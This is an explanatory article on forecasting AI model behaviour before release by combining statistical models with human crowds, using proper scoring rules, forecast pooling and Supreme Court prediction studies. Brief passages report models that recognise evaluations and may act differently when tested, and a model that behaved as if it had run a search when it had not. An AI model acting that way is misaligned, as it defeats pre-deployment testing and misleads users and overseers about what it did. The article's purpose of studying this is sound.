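# Forecasting how an AI system will behave before it is deployed, using statistical models and human crowds together

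## What is being forecast, and how forecasts are judged

Companies that build AI models test each new one before release and use the results to try to forecast how it will behave once the public has it. Forecasts can come from people or from a statistical model, which is a fixed rule, fitted to past data, that turns the features of a case into a forecast. Hybrid forecasting combines the output of a statistical or machine model with human judgment. Researchers have tried versions of it on court rulings, world events and the demand for contraceptives. It might also help developers and regulators predict how a candidate model, one that a company is considering for release, will score on tests that have not yet been run and how often it will misbehave in use.

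### Three targets

The easiest forecasts to check are those of scores on a held-out evaluation, a test whose results the forecaster has not seen. For example, a forecaster might predict how many of the hundred questions on a school mathematics exam a new chatbot will answer correctly, and someone can run the exam and check the prediction the same day. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the policy institute GovAI, proposed using such forecasts as a check on developers. The developer sees the results of a first set of tests and predicts the results of a second set without running it, and a judge grades the predictions. Chan reasons that a developer who cannot predict a further test probably cannot predict real-world behaviour either. Predicting the second set well is weaker evidence that the developer can predict real-world behaviour, because the two sets may resemble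 each other more than either resembles what the public will type.

Forecasters can also predict the rate of a known behavior in use, such as how often a chatbot makes up a fact. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, counted such behaviors in ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. For GPT-5.2 they found 267.7 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, while extremist content appeared in fewer than one reply in 100,000. Checking a forecast of such a rate takes longer than scoring a test, because the developer has to release the model, wait for traffic, draw a sample and have a grader label each reply. OpenAI's grader was an AI model, so its mistakes affect the measured rate that forecasts are judged against.

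The hardest target to forecast is a deployment incident, a harmful or unintended event caused by an AI system in real use, such as an assistant deleting a family's photographs while tidying a disk. Past cases offer some guidance when an incident is of a familiar type, but novel cases have no close precedent in the data or in the forecasters' experience. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, a new kind of failure that would not have been on a forecaster's list of known misbehaviors.

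More testing is not enough, partly because a deployed model answers far more queries than a test includes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, and the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day. Suppose a behavior appears in 2 out of 100,000 replies. If each of n replies has the same independent probability p of showing the behavior, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is about 2 percent for a test of 1,000 prompts, yet ten million replies to the public would contain about 200 instances. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence that rare failures are absent, although a failure during testing does prove that the model can fail in that way.

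Williams and colleagues describe two other problems that larger tests would not solve. Evaluators choose many prompts because they are hard or likely to provoke a failure, so the prompts are a poor sample of ordinary use. Models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and may behave differently when they do. OpenAI tries to address these problems with simulated deployment, in which the candidate model responds to real past conversations. A simulation of one million conversations will probably still miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

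### People, models and mixtures

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, write that every prediction comes from at least one of a single person, typically an expert; a crowd, whose separate forecasts an organizer combines into one; or an algorithm. None of these is best in every case. Zellner, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, concluded from 288 sources that whether human judgement or a quantitative method does better depends on factors such as the amount, quality and form of the data. People tend to do better when data are sparse or when the dataset omits important context, while models can process volumes of data that would overwhelm a person. Both are useful for forecasting how a new AI system will behave, because developers have measured rates from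 earlier models and also know about changes, such as a new tool, that those rates cannot reflect.

The word "hybrid" covers three different arrangements. In the loosest, a program tracks each forecaster's record, drops those with too little experience, and gives more weight to those who have been right more often. Katz and colleagues built their crowds along these lines. No machine forecasts the event itself, so under a strict definition this is a well-run crowd rather than a hybrid.

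People can also adjust a model's forecast. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (Hewage, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, 2025) describes planners at health sites who do this routinely. A planner may have information that the system doesn't, such as that a product is about to be discontinued, or that last year's consumption was low only because stock ran out. The planner sets the final forecast, which may be more or less accurate than the model's.

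Finally, people and a model can forecast separately, and a formula can merge their forecasts. The simplest formula in the survey by Zellner and colleagues is "50% model + 50% manager". For example, if the manager puts an event at 10 percent and the model at 30, the merged forecast is 20. The weights need not be equal. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, built a system called SAGE. On questions with a regular series of past figures, its best version gave the model the weight of eight forecasters of average skill. Leaving SAGE's other adjustments aside, twelve such forecasters at 10 percent and a model at 30 percent would yield (12 × 10 + 8 × 30) / 20, or 18 percent. SAGE used all three arrangements together. It weighted its forecasters by their records, showed some of them model forecasts, and then merged the human and model forecasts,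 which makes it harder to know which part produced a good result.

### Base rates

A sensible starting point for any forecast is the base rate, which is how often the outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Choosing a reference class takes judgment because every case belongs to many classes with different base rates.

An insurer can draw a base rate from thousands of similar drivers, but a forecaster of AI releases has only a handful of earlier models, each of which the developer deliberately changed. Williams and colleagues found 11.4 instances of hateful content per 100,000 replies with OpenAI's GPT-5, 38.0 with GPT-5.1 and 17.8 with GPT-5.2. The previous-rate baseline, which assumes a behavior will be as frequent in the new model as in the last one, gives a forecast of 17.8 for GPT-5.4. Averaging all three earlier models gives about 22. The observed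 rate was 39.0, so both forecasts were much too low.

Base rates matter for judging forecasters as well as for making forecasts. When one outcome is much more common than the other, a forecaster can be right most of the time by always predicting it. In the Supreme Court data of Katz and colleagues, a person who always guessed that the Court would reverse the lower court would have been right in 64.6 percent of cases, against 66.4 percent for a simple majority vote of the crowd. The effect is stronger for rare misbehavior. If 2 replies in 100,000 are harmful, someone who predicts that every reply will be harmless is right 99.998 percent of the time without giving the developer any useful information.

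Chan suggests that a developer who scores close to 50 percent on yes/no predictions understands its model poorly. But 50 percent is the right baseline only when about half the answers are "yes". Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. This alternative seems sounder because the control group can also use an obvious base rate, so the developer gains no advantage by following it.

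### Scoring a probability

A better approach is to ask forecasters for probabilities and grade those. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the best-known score, for predictions of rain. If p is the stated probability of a yes/no event, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the Brier score is (p − x)², averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 90 percent for something that happens scores 0.01, and one of 10 percent scores 0.81. Readers need to check which scale a paper uses, because Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly double the single-event version. SAGE's scores also use the 0-to-2 scale.

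The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The penalty is 2.30 for giving 10 percent to an event that occurs, 4.61 for giving it 1 percent, and infinite for giving it zero. The Brier penalties for the same forecasts differ much less, at 0.81, 0.98 and 1. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, another such site, uses the logarithmic score.

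Suppose an event happens in 20 of 100 cases, a base rate of 20 percent. The first forecaster in the table below says 20 percent every time. The second can partly tell the cases apart. It says 60 percent in 20 cases, where the event happens 12 times, and 10 percent in the other 80, where it happens 8 times. The third sorts the cases the same way but says 100 percent for the first group and 0 percent for the second. The fourth always says 0 percent. The count of correct calls treats any probability above 50 percent as a "yes".

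| Forecaster | Correct calls | Brier score (0 to 1) | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | 80 of 100 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 60% or 10%, depending on the case | 84 of 100 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| 100% or 0%, depending on the case | 84 of 100 | 0.16 | infinite |
| Always 0% | 80 of 100 | 0.20 | infinite |

The first two forecasters are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When the second one says 60 percent, the event happens in 60 percent of those cases. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, since anyone who knows the base rate can be calibrated by repeating it. The two forecasters differ in how well they discriminate between cases, which improves the Brier score but not calibration. The third forecaster discriminates just as well but loses the whole advantage by being overconfident.

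Forecasters often have some discrimination but poor calibration. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained about half the time. The forecasts still carried information, because rain was much rarer when the stated chance was low. A simple statistical correction can adjust the stated probabilities in such cases.

Both scores are also proper, which matters when money or a release decision depends on the result. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Someone who believes 20 percent expects a Brier score of 0.16 from reporting 20 percent and a worse score of 0.20 from reporting zero. The plain distance between forecast and outcome, which the teaching notes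 *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) list beside the other two, is not proper, though it looks equally reasonable. Under that rule, the same person expects a penalty of 0.32 from reporting 20 percent and only 0.20 from reporting zero, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Chan sees a related danger in regulation. Underestimating what a model can do may harm society more than overestimating it, but a regulator that punishes underestimates more heavily gives developers a reason to inflate every estimate.

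### Comparing very small rates

Forecasts of misbehavior in use also need a measure of relative error, because small differences matter more when rates are low. Suppose a developer predicts a harmful behavior in 2 replies per 100,000 and the true figure is 20. The difference is 0.018 of a percentage point, which would be trivial if the rates were around 40 percent. Over ten million replies, however, it means 2,000 harmful replies where the developer had planned for 200. The squared error still adds only about three hundred-millionths to the Brier score. Williams and colleagues therefore divide the larger rate by the smaller, which makes this forecast wrong by a factor of ten. They do the same whether a forecast is too high or too low. Jones and colleagues use the difference between the logarithms of the rates, which is equivalent, but they also report plain differences because those are more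 informative when probabilities are large. For example, a forecast of 45 percent against a truth of 90 is wrong by the same factor of two as a forecast of 1 in 100,000 against a truth of 2, though the plain difference is far larger.

For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues used the logarithmic score instead. It penalizes predicting 2 when the truth is 20 about twice as heavily as predicting 20 when the truth is 2. It also gives common behaviors far more weight, so the penalty for missing by a factor of two is about a hundred times as large for a behavior that occurs 100 times in 100,000 as for one that occurs once. A method can therefore have a smaller typical ratio error across a list of behaviors and still have a worse average logarithmic score.

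Ratios are also unstable when counts are low and unusable when a count is zero. The OpenAI team handles zeros by adding half an event to the count and one reply to the sample, so that no instances in 100,000 replies becomes a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000. Random variation is harder to remove. If the true rate is 2 in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 replies will contain no instances about one time in seven, and four or more about as often, so a forecast can appear to be off by a factor of two even when it matches the true rate.

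## Why combining forecasts can reduce error, and when it cannot

When two forecasts are wrong for different reasons, averaging them cancels part of the error. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. They thought it unwise to keep only the better forecast, as businesses usually did, because the discarded one nearly always holds some useful information. It may draw on facts that the other left out, or it may assume a different relationship between the same facts. In the second case, they warned, the combination will not necessarily beat the better forecast.

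### Averaging two forecasts

Suppose a statistical model and a crowd each predict a candidate model's score on a held-out evaluation. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many cases. The errors have standard deviations s1 for the statistical model and s2 for the crowd, and r is the correlation between them. A combined forecast puts weight w on the statistical model and 1 − w on the crowd, so its error is w times the first error plus 1 − w times the second. The variance of that error, which is also its average squared size, is

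w²·s1² + (1 − w)²·s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2

To find the weight that makes this smallest, differentiate with respect to w and set the result to zero:

2w·s1² − 2(1 − w)·s2² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·s1·s2 = 0

Solving for w gives the best weight on the statistical model:

w = (s2² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

If the two sources' errors have the same standard deviation s and correlation r, the best weight is one half, and the variance of the combined error is s²(1 + r)/2. Averaging then halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated, reduces it by a quarter when r is 0.5, and leaves it unchanged when r is 1.

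Suppose the statistical model's errors have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and the crowd's have one of 8. If the errors are uncorrelated, a plain average of the two forecasts has a variance of (36 + 64)/4 = 25, or a standard deviation of 5 points, which is lower than either source's. Giving the model the best weight, 0.64, lowers this only to 4.8. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the plain average has a variance of (36 + 64 + 72)/4 = 43, or a standard deviation of 6.6 points. This is higher than the model's 6, so the developer would do better to use the model alone.

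| Correlation of errors | Standard deviation, plain average | Best weight on the statistical model | Standard deviation, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.64 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 5.9 | 0.73 | 5.6 |
| 0.75 | 6.6 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.8 | 1.53 | 5.7 |

In the last row, the crowd's weight is negative because its errors are much larger than the statistical model's and strongly correlated with them. When the crowd's forecast is higher than the model's, both are probably too high. Using this to improve the combined forecast requires an accurate value of r, which developers rarely have.

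Even when two sources' errors are uncorrelated, a plain average can be less accurate than the better source alone. This happens when the standard deviation of the worse source's errors is more than about 1.7 times that of the better one's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to about 1.3 times.

For a single case, averaging two forecasts gives a smaller error than their mean error only when they fall on opposite sides of the truth, which *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, calls bracketing. If the true score is 70 and the forecasts are 64 and 74, their average misses by 1 point, while the forecasts miss by 6 and 4. If the forecasts are 74 and 80, they miss by 4 and 10, and their average misses by 7, the mean of those two errors. The error of an average is therefore never larger than the mean error of its sources, though it can be larger than the error of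 the better one.

### Estimating the weights

The formula needs s1, s2 and r, which forecasters have to estimate from past errors. Estimating them often isn't worth the trouble. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than fifty years of research and concluded that plain averages are hard to beat, even though estimated weights should be better in theory. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) examined 6,648 groups of three professional forecasters who had predicted economic growth for more than 40 of the same quarters. On new data, the plain average beat the estimated weights in about half of the groups.

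Their explanation is that the best weights improve little on a plain average when forecasters are similarly accurate and their errors are positively correlated, as in this survey, while estimating the weights adds error of its own. With m forecasts and T past cases, estimation increases the squared error by a proportion of roughly (m − 1)/T. In the uncorrelated example above, a plain average has about 9 percent more squared error than the best weights, so a developer would need about 12 past cases before estimated weights did better than a plain average. A company with three or four comparable releases should probably use equal weights unless it has good reason to think one source is much worse. Testing each release on many evaluations helps less than it seems to, because one surprise can move all the scores together.

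### Pooling probabilities

Forecasts of whether something will happen raise another problem, because there are several reasonable ways to average probabilities. Suppose three forecasters put the chance that a candidate model will cause a certain kind of deployment incident at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The mean is 3.7 percent and the median is 1 percent. A third option is to average the log-odds, which are the logarithms of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. A probability of 10 percent, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. Converting the average log-odds back to a probability gives just over 1 percent here.

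The mean depends heavily on the highest forecast, whereas the median would be the same if that forecast were 90 percent. Ignoring how high that forecast is makes sense if the forecaster was careless, but is a mistake if they were the only one to read the test logs. Averaging log-odds uses all three forecasts, but a single forecast of zero makes the result zero whatever the others are. The evidence doesn't settle which method to use. Wang and colleagues found little agreement on whether the mean or the median does better for numerical forecasts, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which pooled repeated forecasts by an AI system, reports that log-odds averaging did not consistently do better than the mean.

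*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) argues that the right rule for combining probabilities depends on what they represent. The mean is correct when each probability applies under a different circumstance. For example, if an incident has a 10 percent chance when the model ships with a web browser and a 1 percent chance when it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is 5.5 percent.

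When forecasters hold different evidence about the same case, any average of their forecasts is too cautious. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each correctly puts the chance that it has two heads at 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the pooled forecast should also be 2/3, but if they watched different flips, it should be 4/5. The individual forecasts are the same either way, so whoever pools them has to know whether the forecasters saw the same flip.

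The usual remedy is extremizing, which means pushing a pooled forecast further from 50 percent, for instance by multiplying the average log-odds by a number greater than one. Doubling the log-odds in the coin example turns 2/3 into 4/5. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a log-odds method with one adjustable number of this kind. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, the method beat several widely used ones.

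*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving a combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent can make it more accurate. The first reason is that probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent, so random errors near either end tend to pull the mean toward the middle, though not the median and arguably not the average of log-odds. The second reason applies to all three methods. Each forecaster stays cautious because they know they have only part of the evidence, but the group as a whole has more.

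Extremizing is therefore justified when forecasters are calibrated and have largely separate evidence. It is much harder to justify when they have read the same reports or are already overconfident. Tammet and colleagues show that if two forecasters have separate evidence and each reports log-odds twice as large as their own evidence supports, the plain average of the log-odds is exactly right, and extremizing it would make the forecast too extreme.

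### Base rates and double counting

A base rate and a judgment about the case at hand combine by multiplication. The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the new evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not, and

updated odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a misbehavior at least doubled in 2 of 10 comparable past releases, so the prior odds are 2 to 8, or 0.25. The candidate model has a new tool, and a reviewer judges that such a tool is three times as likely to appear in a release where the misbehavior at least doubles as in one where it doesn't. Multiplying the prior odds by three gives updated odds of 0.75, or a probability of about 43 percent.

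This goes wrong if the statistical model already included the tool. Its forecast would then already be 43 percent, and a reviewer who multiplied the odds by three again would reach 69 percent by counting the same evidence twice. But 69 percent would be correct if the second factor of three came from separate evidence, such as a worrying result in early testing. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the person combining the forecasts has to find out what evidence each forecast was based on.

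Combining forecasts can also count the base rate twice. Suppose two reviewers start from the 20 percent base rate, and each finds separate evidence that raises their forecast to 43 percent. Multiplying their odds gives 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, or 36 percent, which is lower than either forecast even though both reviewers found reasons to go up. Tammet and colleagues correct this by dividing by the prior odds (0.25) once, which gives 2.25, or 69 percent.

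Doubling the average log-odds gives the same misleading 36 percent, because it moves the forecast away from 50 percent when the evidence pointed away from the base rate of 20 percent. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) instead defines extremizing as moving a forecast away from the base rate. By that definition, a 40 percent forecast of rain in Phoenix, where it rains on about 10 percent of days, is more extreme than a 30 percent one. The paper also finds that when forecasters share information, their average should be moved less, and sometimes should be pulled back toward the base rate. The published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, reports that its method pulled the average back in 18 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, and did so much more often when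 the individual forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

People who consult an AI can make the same mistake themselves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI's evidence as independent of their own when the two overlap, and so counts the shared evidence twice. If the AI's information is only a noisier copy of what the person already knew, the person would do better to ignore it. SAGE ran a similar risk because it showed some forecasters a model's forecast and then merged their forecasts with the model's. Collecting people's forecasts before they see the model's output avoids this form of double counting, though people may still have used the same data as the model.

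### Errors that everyone shares

Adding forecasters reduces some errors but not others. Suppose each forecaster's error is the sum of a part that all of them share and a part of their own, unrelated to anyone else's. Averaging n forecasts divides the variance of the individual part by n and leaves the shared part as it was. If all the forecasters have standard deviation s and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is

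r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/n

This never falls below r·s², however large the crowd. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, treat a set of n dependent sources as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, which in this simple case is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred forecasters are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and adding more forecasters can never raise that number above 5.

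Language models seem to share more of their errors than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical of human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Part of this correlation is unavoidable because Spiro measured errors against outcomes coded 0 or 1, so two forecasters who sensibly say 50 percent about the same coin toss have perfectly correlated errors. But all three models also made a real mistake in common, overestimating the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. These models are old, but newer ones may not be more independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites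 two studies from 2025 that found errors more correlated among more capable models.

For a hybrid forecast, the correlation between people's errors and the machine's matters most. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied a person who knows that an AI's forecasts carry at least some information but not how accurate they are. If the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, a cautious rule for using the AI is guaranteed to reduce expected error. If they are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is informative enough, and the person inaccurate enough, to make up for the correlation. In real forecasting and social science data, the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Telling the language model to look for factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but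 did not reliably remove it.

One likely reason is that people and models learn from the same past. Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 between language models' biases by topic and those of Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT existed. This is weak evidence, since it rests on only five topics and the resemblance disappeared in later questions. Still, a statistical model fitted to earlier AI releases and a forecaster who remembers those releases will both predict that the next one will resemble them. For hateful content in GPT-5.4, the previous-rate baseline and the average of earlier rates were both much too low, so no weighted average of the two would have been close to the actual rate.

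In a novel case, people and a statistical model may agree only because neither has information about similar cases. Extremizing their combined forecast then makes it less accurate. If they all give an unfamiliar failure a 2 percent chance because it has rarely happened before, doubling the log-odds lowers the forecast to 0.04 percent, and the logarithmic penalty if the failure occurs roughly doubles, from 3.9 to 7.8.

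A crowd and a statistical model can make quite different errors on routine releases and still miss the same new failure, so error correlations measured on routine releases may make combining them look safer than it is. Adding more forecasters with the same background would not help much. A single tester who has used the candidate model might help more, because the tester's evidence comes from the new system rather than from its predecessors.

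## Supreme Court forecasts by models, experts and crowds

The U.S. Supreme Court is a good test of these arguments because statistical models, legal experts and crowds have all forecast its rulings, sometimes in the same cases. Its nine justices review lower-court decisions and usually vote to affirm or reverse them. Both sides file written briefs, the justices question the lawyers at a public hearing called oral argument, and the ruling follows weeks or months later. A term starts in October and runs to the following summer, so the 2024 term ended in mid-2025.

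The Court chooses most of its cases and tends to pick ones it thinks the lower court got wrong, so reversal is the more common result. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) put the reversal rate at 63 percent over 35 recent terms, and *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) found 73 percent in the 2024 term. A forecaster therefore has to do better than always guessing "reverse", which is right about two times in three.

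### Legal experts against a statistical model

In *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, Martin, Quinn and colleagues compared how well a statistical model and legal experts forecast each case of the 2002 term before oral argument. The model used only six facts: which regional appeals court the case came from, the area of law, the type of party on each side, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the party appealing had raised a constitutional challenge.

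The researchers fitted eleven classification trees to the 628 cases that the same nine justices had decided together. A classification tree sorts cases by one feature after another until it reaches a prediction. One tree predicted whether a ruling would be unanimously liberal, and another whether it would be unanimously conservative. If these two gave no clear answer, the other nine trees each predicted one justice's vote, and the majority of those votes became the forecast.

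Such a model makes the same prediction for any two cases with the same six features. The tree for Justice O'Connor predicted a vote to reverse whenever the lower court's ruling was liberal. Two cases that term concerned the use of race in university admissions, one at a law school and one for undergraduates. The model predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both, but she did so only in the undergraduate case.

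The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. Each expert predicted only cases in their field. They could use any information they liked but did not discuss the cases with each other.

The model predicted 51 of 68 cases correctly, or 75 percent, while the experts got 59.1 percent of their 171 forecasts right. The experts were slightly better at predicting individual votes, with 67.9 percent correct against the model's 66.7 percent. A forecaster can get more votes right but fewer cases, because misjudging only one member of the majority in a 5–4 ruling means predicting the wrong winner. The experts did worst on O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote.

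The 16-point gap is between the model and individual experts. The experts' accuracy rises to 65.6 percent when their majority view in each case is used, leaving out seven cases in which two experts disagreed and no third broke the tie. With so few cases, the model's lead over this small crowd could easily be due to chance. Martin and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.26, assuming that a third expert would have broken each tie with average accuracy. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good.) The team also had to replace the model forecasts it first posted online, because a programming bug had garbled the trees' predictions.

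The experts did better than the model in cases about judicial power, which mostly concerned narrow points of procedure. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, the Court decided whether a statute's wording prevented a lawsuit begun in state court from being moved to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted a unanimous vote to affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. The experts also predicted votes better in federalism cases. Martin and colleagues suggest that these cases depended on details of wording and precedent that the model's six features could not capture. There were only eight judicial-power cases and five federalism cases, so this is weak evidence of a pattern.

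Information from oral argument may have mattered more than expertise. Epstein, in *Introduction to the Symposium*, reports that Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the *New York Times*, predicted 16 cases that term and got 12 right, the same 75 percent as the model. She made her predictions after oral argument and relied on it heavily. Unlike the model and the experts, she could also skip cases she found unclear.

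### A model for two centuries of rulings

A model built for nine particular justices stops working when one of them retires. The 2016 study by Katz and colleagues therefore used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many classification trees, each fitted to a different random part of the data. Before every term from 1816 to 2015, the program added trees fitted only to earlier terms, and it usually built a new forest when the Court's membership changed. It correctly predicted 70.2 percent of about 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9 percent of the justices' votes.

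The model's margin over "always guess reverse" depends on the period. Over the two centuries, the Court reversed in only about 40 percent of cases, so the model beat that rule by about 30 percentage points. That margin is weak evidence of the model's skill, because "affirm" was the more sensible guess for most of the Court's history. A fairer rule is to guess whichever outcome was more common in the previous ten terms. That rule was right in 67.5 percent of cases, only 2.7 points behind the model, though it had a small unfair advantage because the researchers chose ten terms after seeing which window worked best.

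The model was also weakest in the most recent period, which matters most to forecasters today. It had beaten the simple rules for more than a century, but its accuracy fell relative to theirs under Chief Justice Roberts, who took office in 2005. When Stiglitz reran it on the 2024 term, it got 75 percent of cases right, against 73 percent for always guessing "reverse". This lead disappeared when Stiglitz removed information available only after oral argument, such as how long the justices take to rule. The eleven-tree method, refitted to recent cases, scored 72 percent.

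### The FantasySCOTUS crowd

In 2009 the law professor Josh Blackman started FantasySCOTUS, an online contest in which anyone can predict how each justice will vote. Prizes have ranged from a golden gavel to $10,000. Blackman's blog post *FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog* (2011) reported that the crowd got 11 of the last 14 cases of a term right (79 percent), while a prominent Court expert got 9 (64 percent). But the expert had made no prediction in two of those cases, and he got 75 percent of the other 12 right. With so few cases, counting those two as misses made the crowd's lead look much larger.

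The crowd study by Katz and colleagues is much larger, with 7,284 participants, 425 cases and 636,859 predicted votes from the 2011 to 2016 terms. The researchers kept only each person's last prediction before the day of the ruling. The average participant took part in 1.09 terms, 108 people took part in at least three, and only six took part in all of them. Bigger prizes and more marketing brought in newcomers who tended to leave sooner. Participants made fewer than 3 percent of the predictions they could have made.

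Turnover makes it hard to pick good forecasters, because most people have hardly any record to judge. The researchers tried several rules. Some required a person to have predicted a minimum number of earlier cases, or to have been right in at least 62 or 70 percent of them. Others required a record too good to be likely by chance, or kept only the top-ranked people, with the number kept ranging from 1 to 99. The researchers then weighted the remaining people equally or gave more weight to those who ranked higher. Combining these choices gave 277,201 crowd models, each using only results known before the ruling it predicted.

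| Forecasting rule, 2011–2016 terms | Cases right |
|---|---|
| Always guess "reverse" | 64.6% |
| Majority of all participants | 66.4% |
| Most accurate participant so far | 65.7% |
| Most accurate participant with at least five earlier cases | 72.8% |
| Typical crowd model | about 74% |
| Best crowd model | 80.8% |

Following the most accurate participant did no better than taking a simple majority vote until the researchers considered only participants who had predicted at least five earlier cases. Without that requirement, the leader is often a newcomer with a short lucky streak. Someone who always guesses "reverse" has about a 27 percent chance of getting the first three cases right, so a contest with hundreds of newcomers will have many perfect records after three cases.

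The best crowd model used people with at least five earlier cases, kept the 22 who ranked highest, and gave the top person about eight times the weight of the lowest-ranked. Its 80.8 percent accuracy overstates what someone choosing a crowd model in 2011 could have expected. Each forecast used only past data, but the researchers picked the best model after seeing the results of all the cases. With that many candidates, some will do well by luck. If a thousand independent crowd models each had a true accuracy of 74 percent, the luckiest would probably get about 81 percent of 425 cases right.

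The actual models overlap heavily because they draw on the same people, and some really are better than others, so luck may not explain the whole difference between 74 and 80.8 percent. Katz and colleagues also argue that a good rule is easy to guess, since using just ten people who have each forecast at least ten earlier cases already produces one of the better models. But they learned this from the same data. Choosing a rule on the first three terms and testing it on the last three would give a fairer estimate. Until someone does that, the typical 74 percent is the safer figure for a rule chosen in advance. That is still better than the base rate, and all but eight of the 277,201 models beat "always guess reverse".

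The contest has continued with fewer players. *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that the crowd correctly predicted 83 percent of cases in the 2023 term and 76 percent in the 2024 term. With fewer than 60 cases in each term, chance could easily explain the seven-point drop.

### Language models and the 2024 term

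Stiglitz trained a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, to predict each justice's vote. The training data covered every case from the 2010 to 2023 terms, with a structured summary of the lower court's decision, the briefs and the questions at oral argument for each. Stiglitz then tested the model on the 2024 term. The table compares its results with those of the crowd and older methods on the same term.

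| Forecaster, 2024 term | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "reverse" | 73% | 65% |
| Eleven-tree method, refitted | 72% | 68% |
| Random forest, information up to oral argument | 73% | 68% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% | about 80% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 71% | 70% |
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |

Stiglitz reports that the model predicted case outcomes better than the crowd did, but did not do better on justices' votes. The model was right in 46 of 56 cases and the crowd in 42 of 55, but one term is too short to show that the model is better at forecasting cases. If the two had forecast separate sets of cases, the difference of about 6 percentage points would have a standard error of about 8.

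Because they forecast nearly the same cases, a better comparison uses only the cases where one was right and the other wrong. Suppose there were just four of these and the model was right in all of them, which is the split most favorable to it. Two equally good forecasters would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight. If the two disagreed about a fifth of all cases, an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 6 percentage points would require about 430 cases, or nearly eight terms. The Court's membership would probably change in that time.

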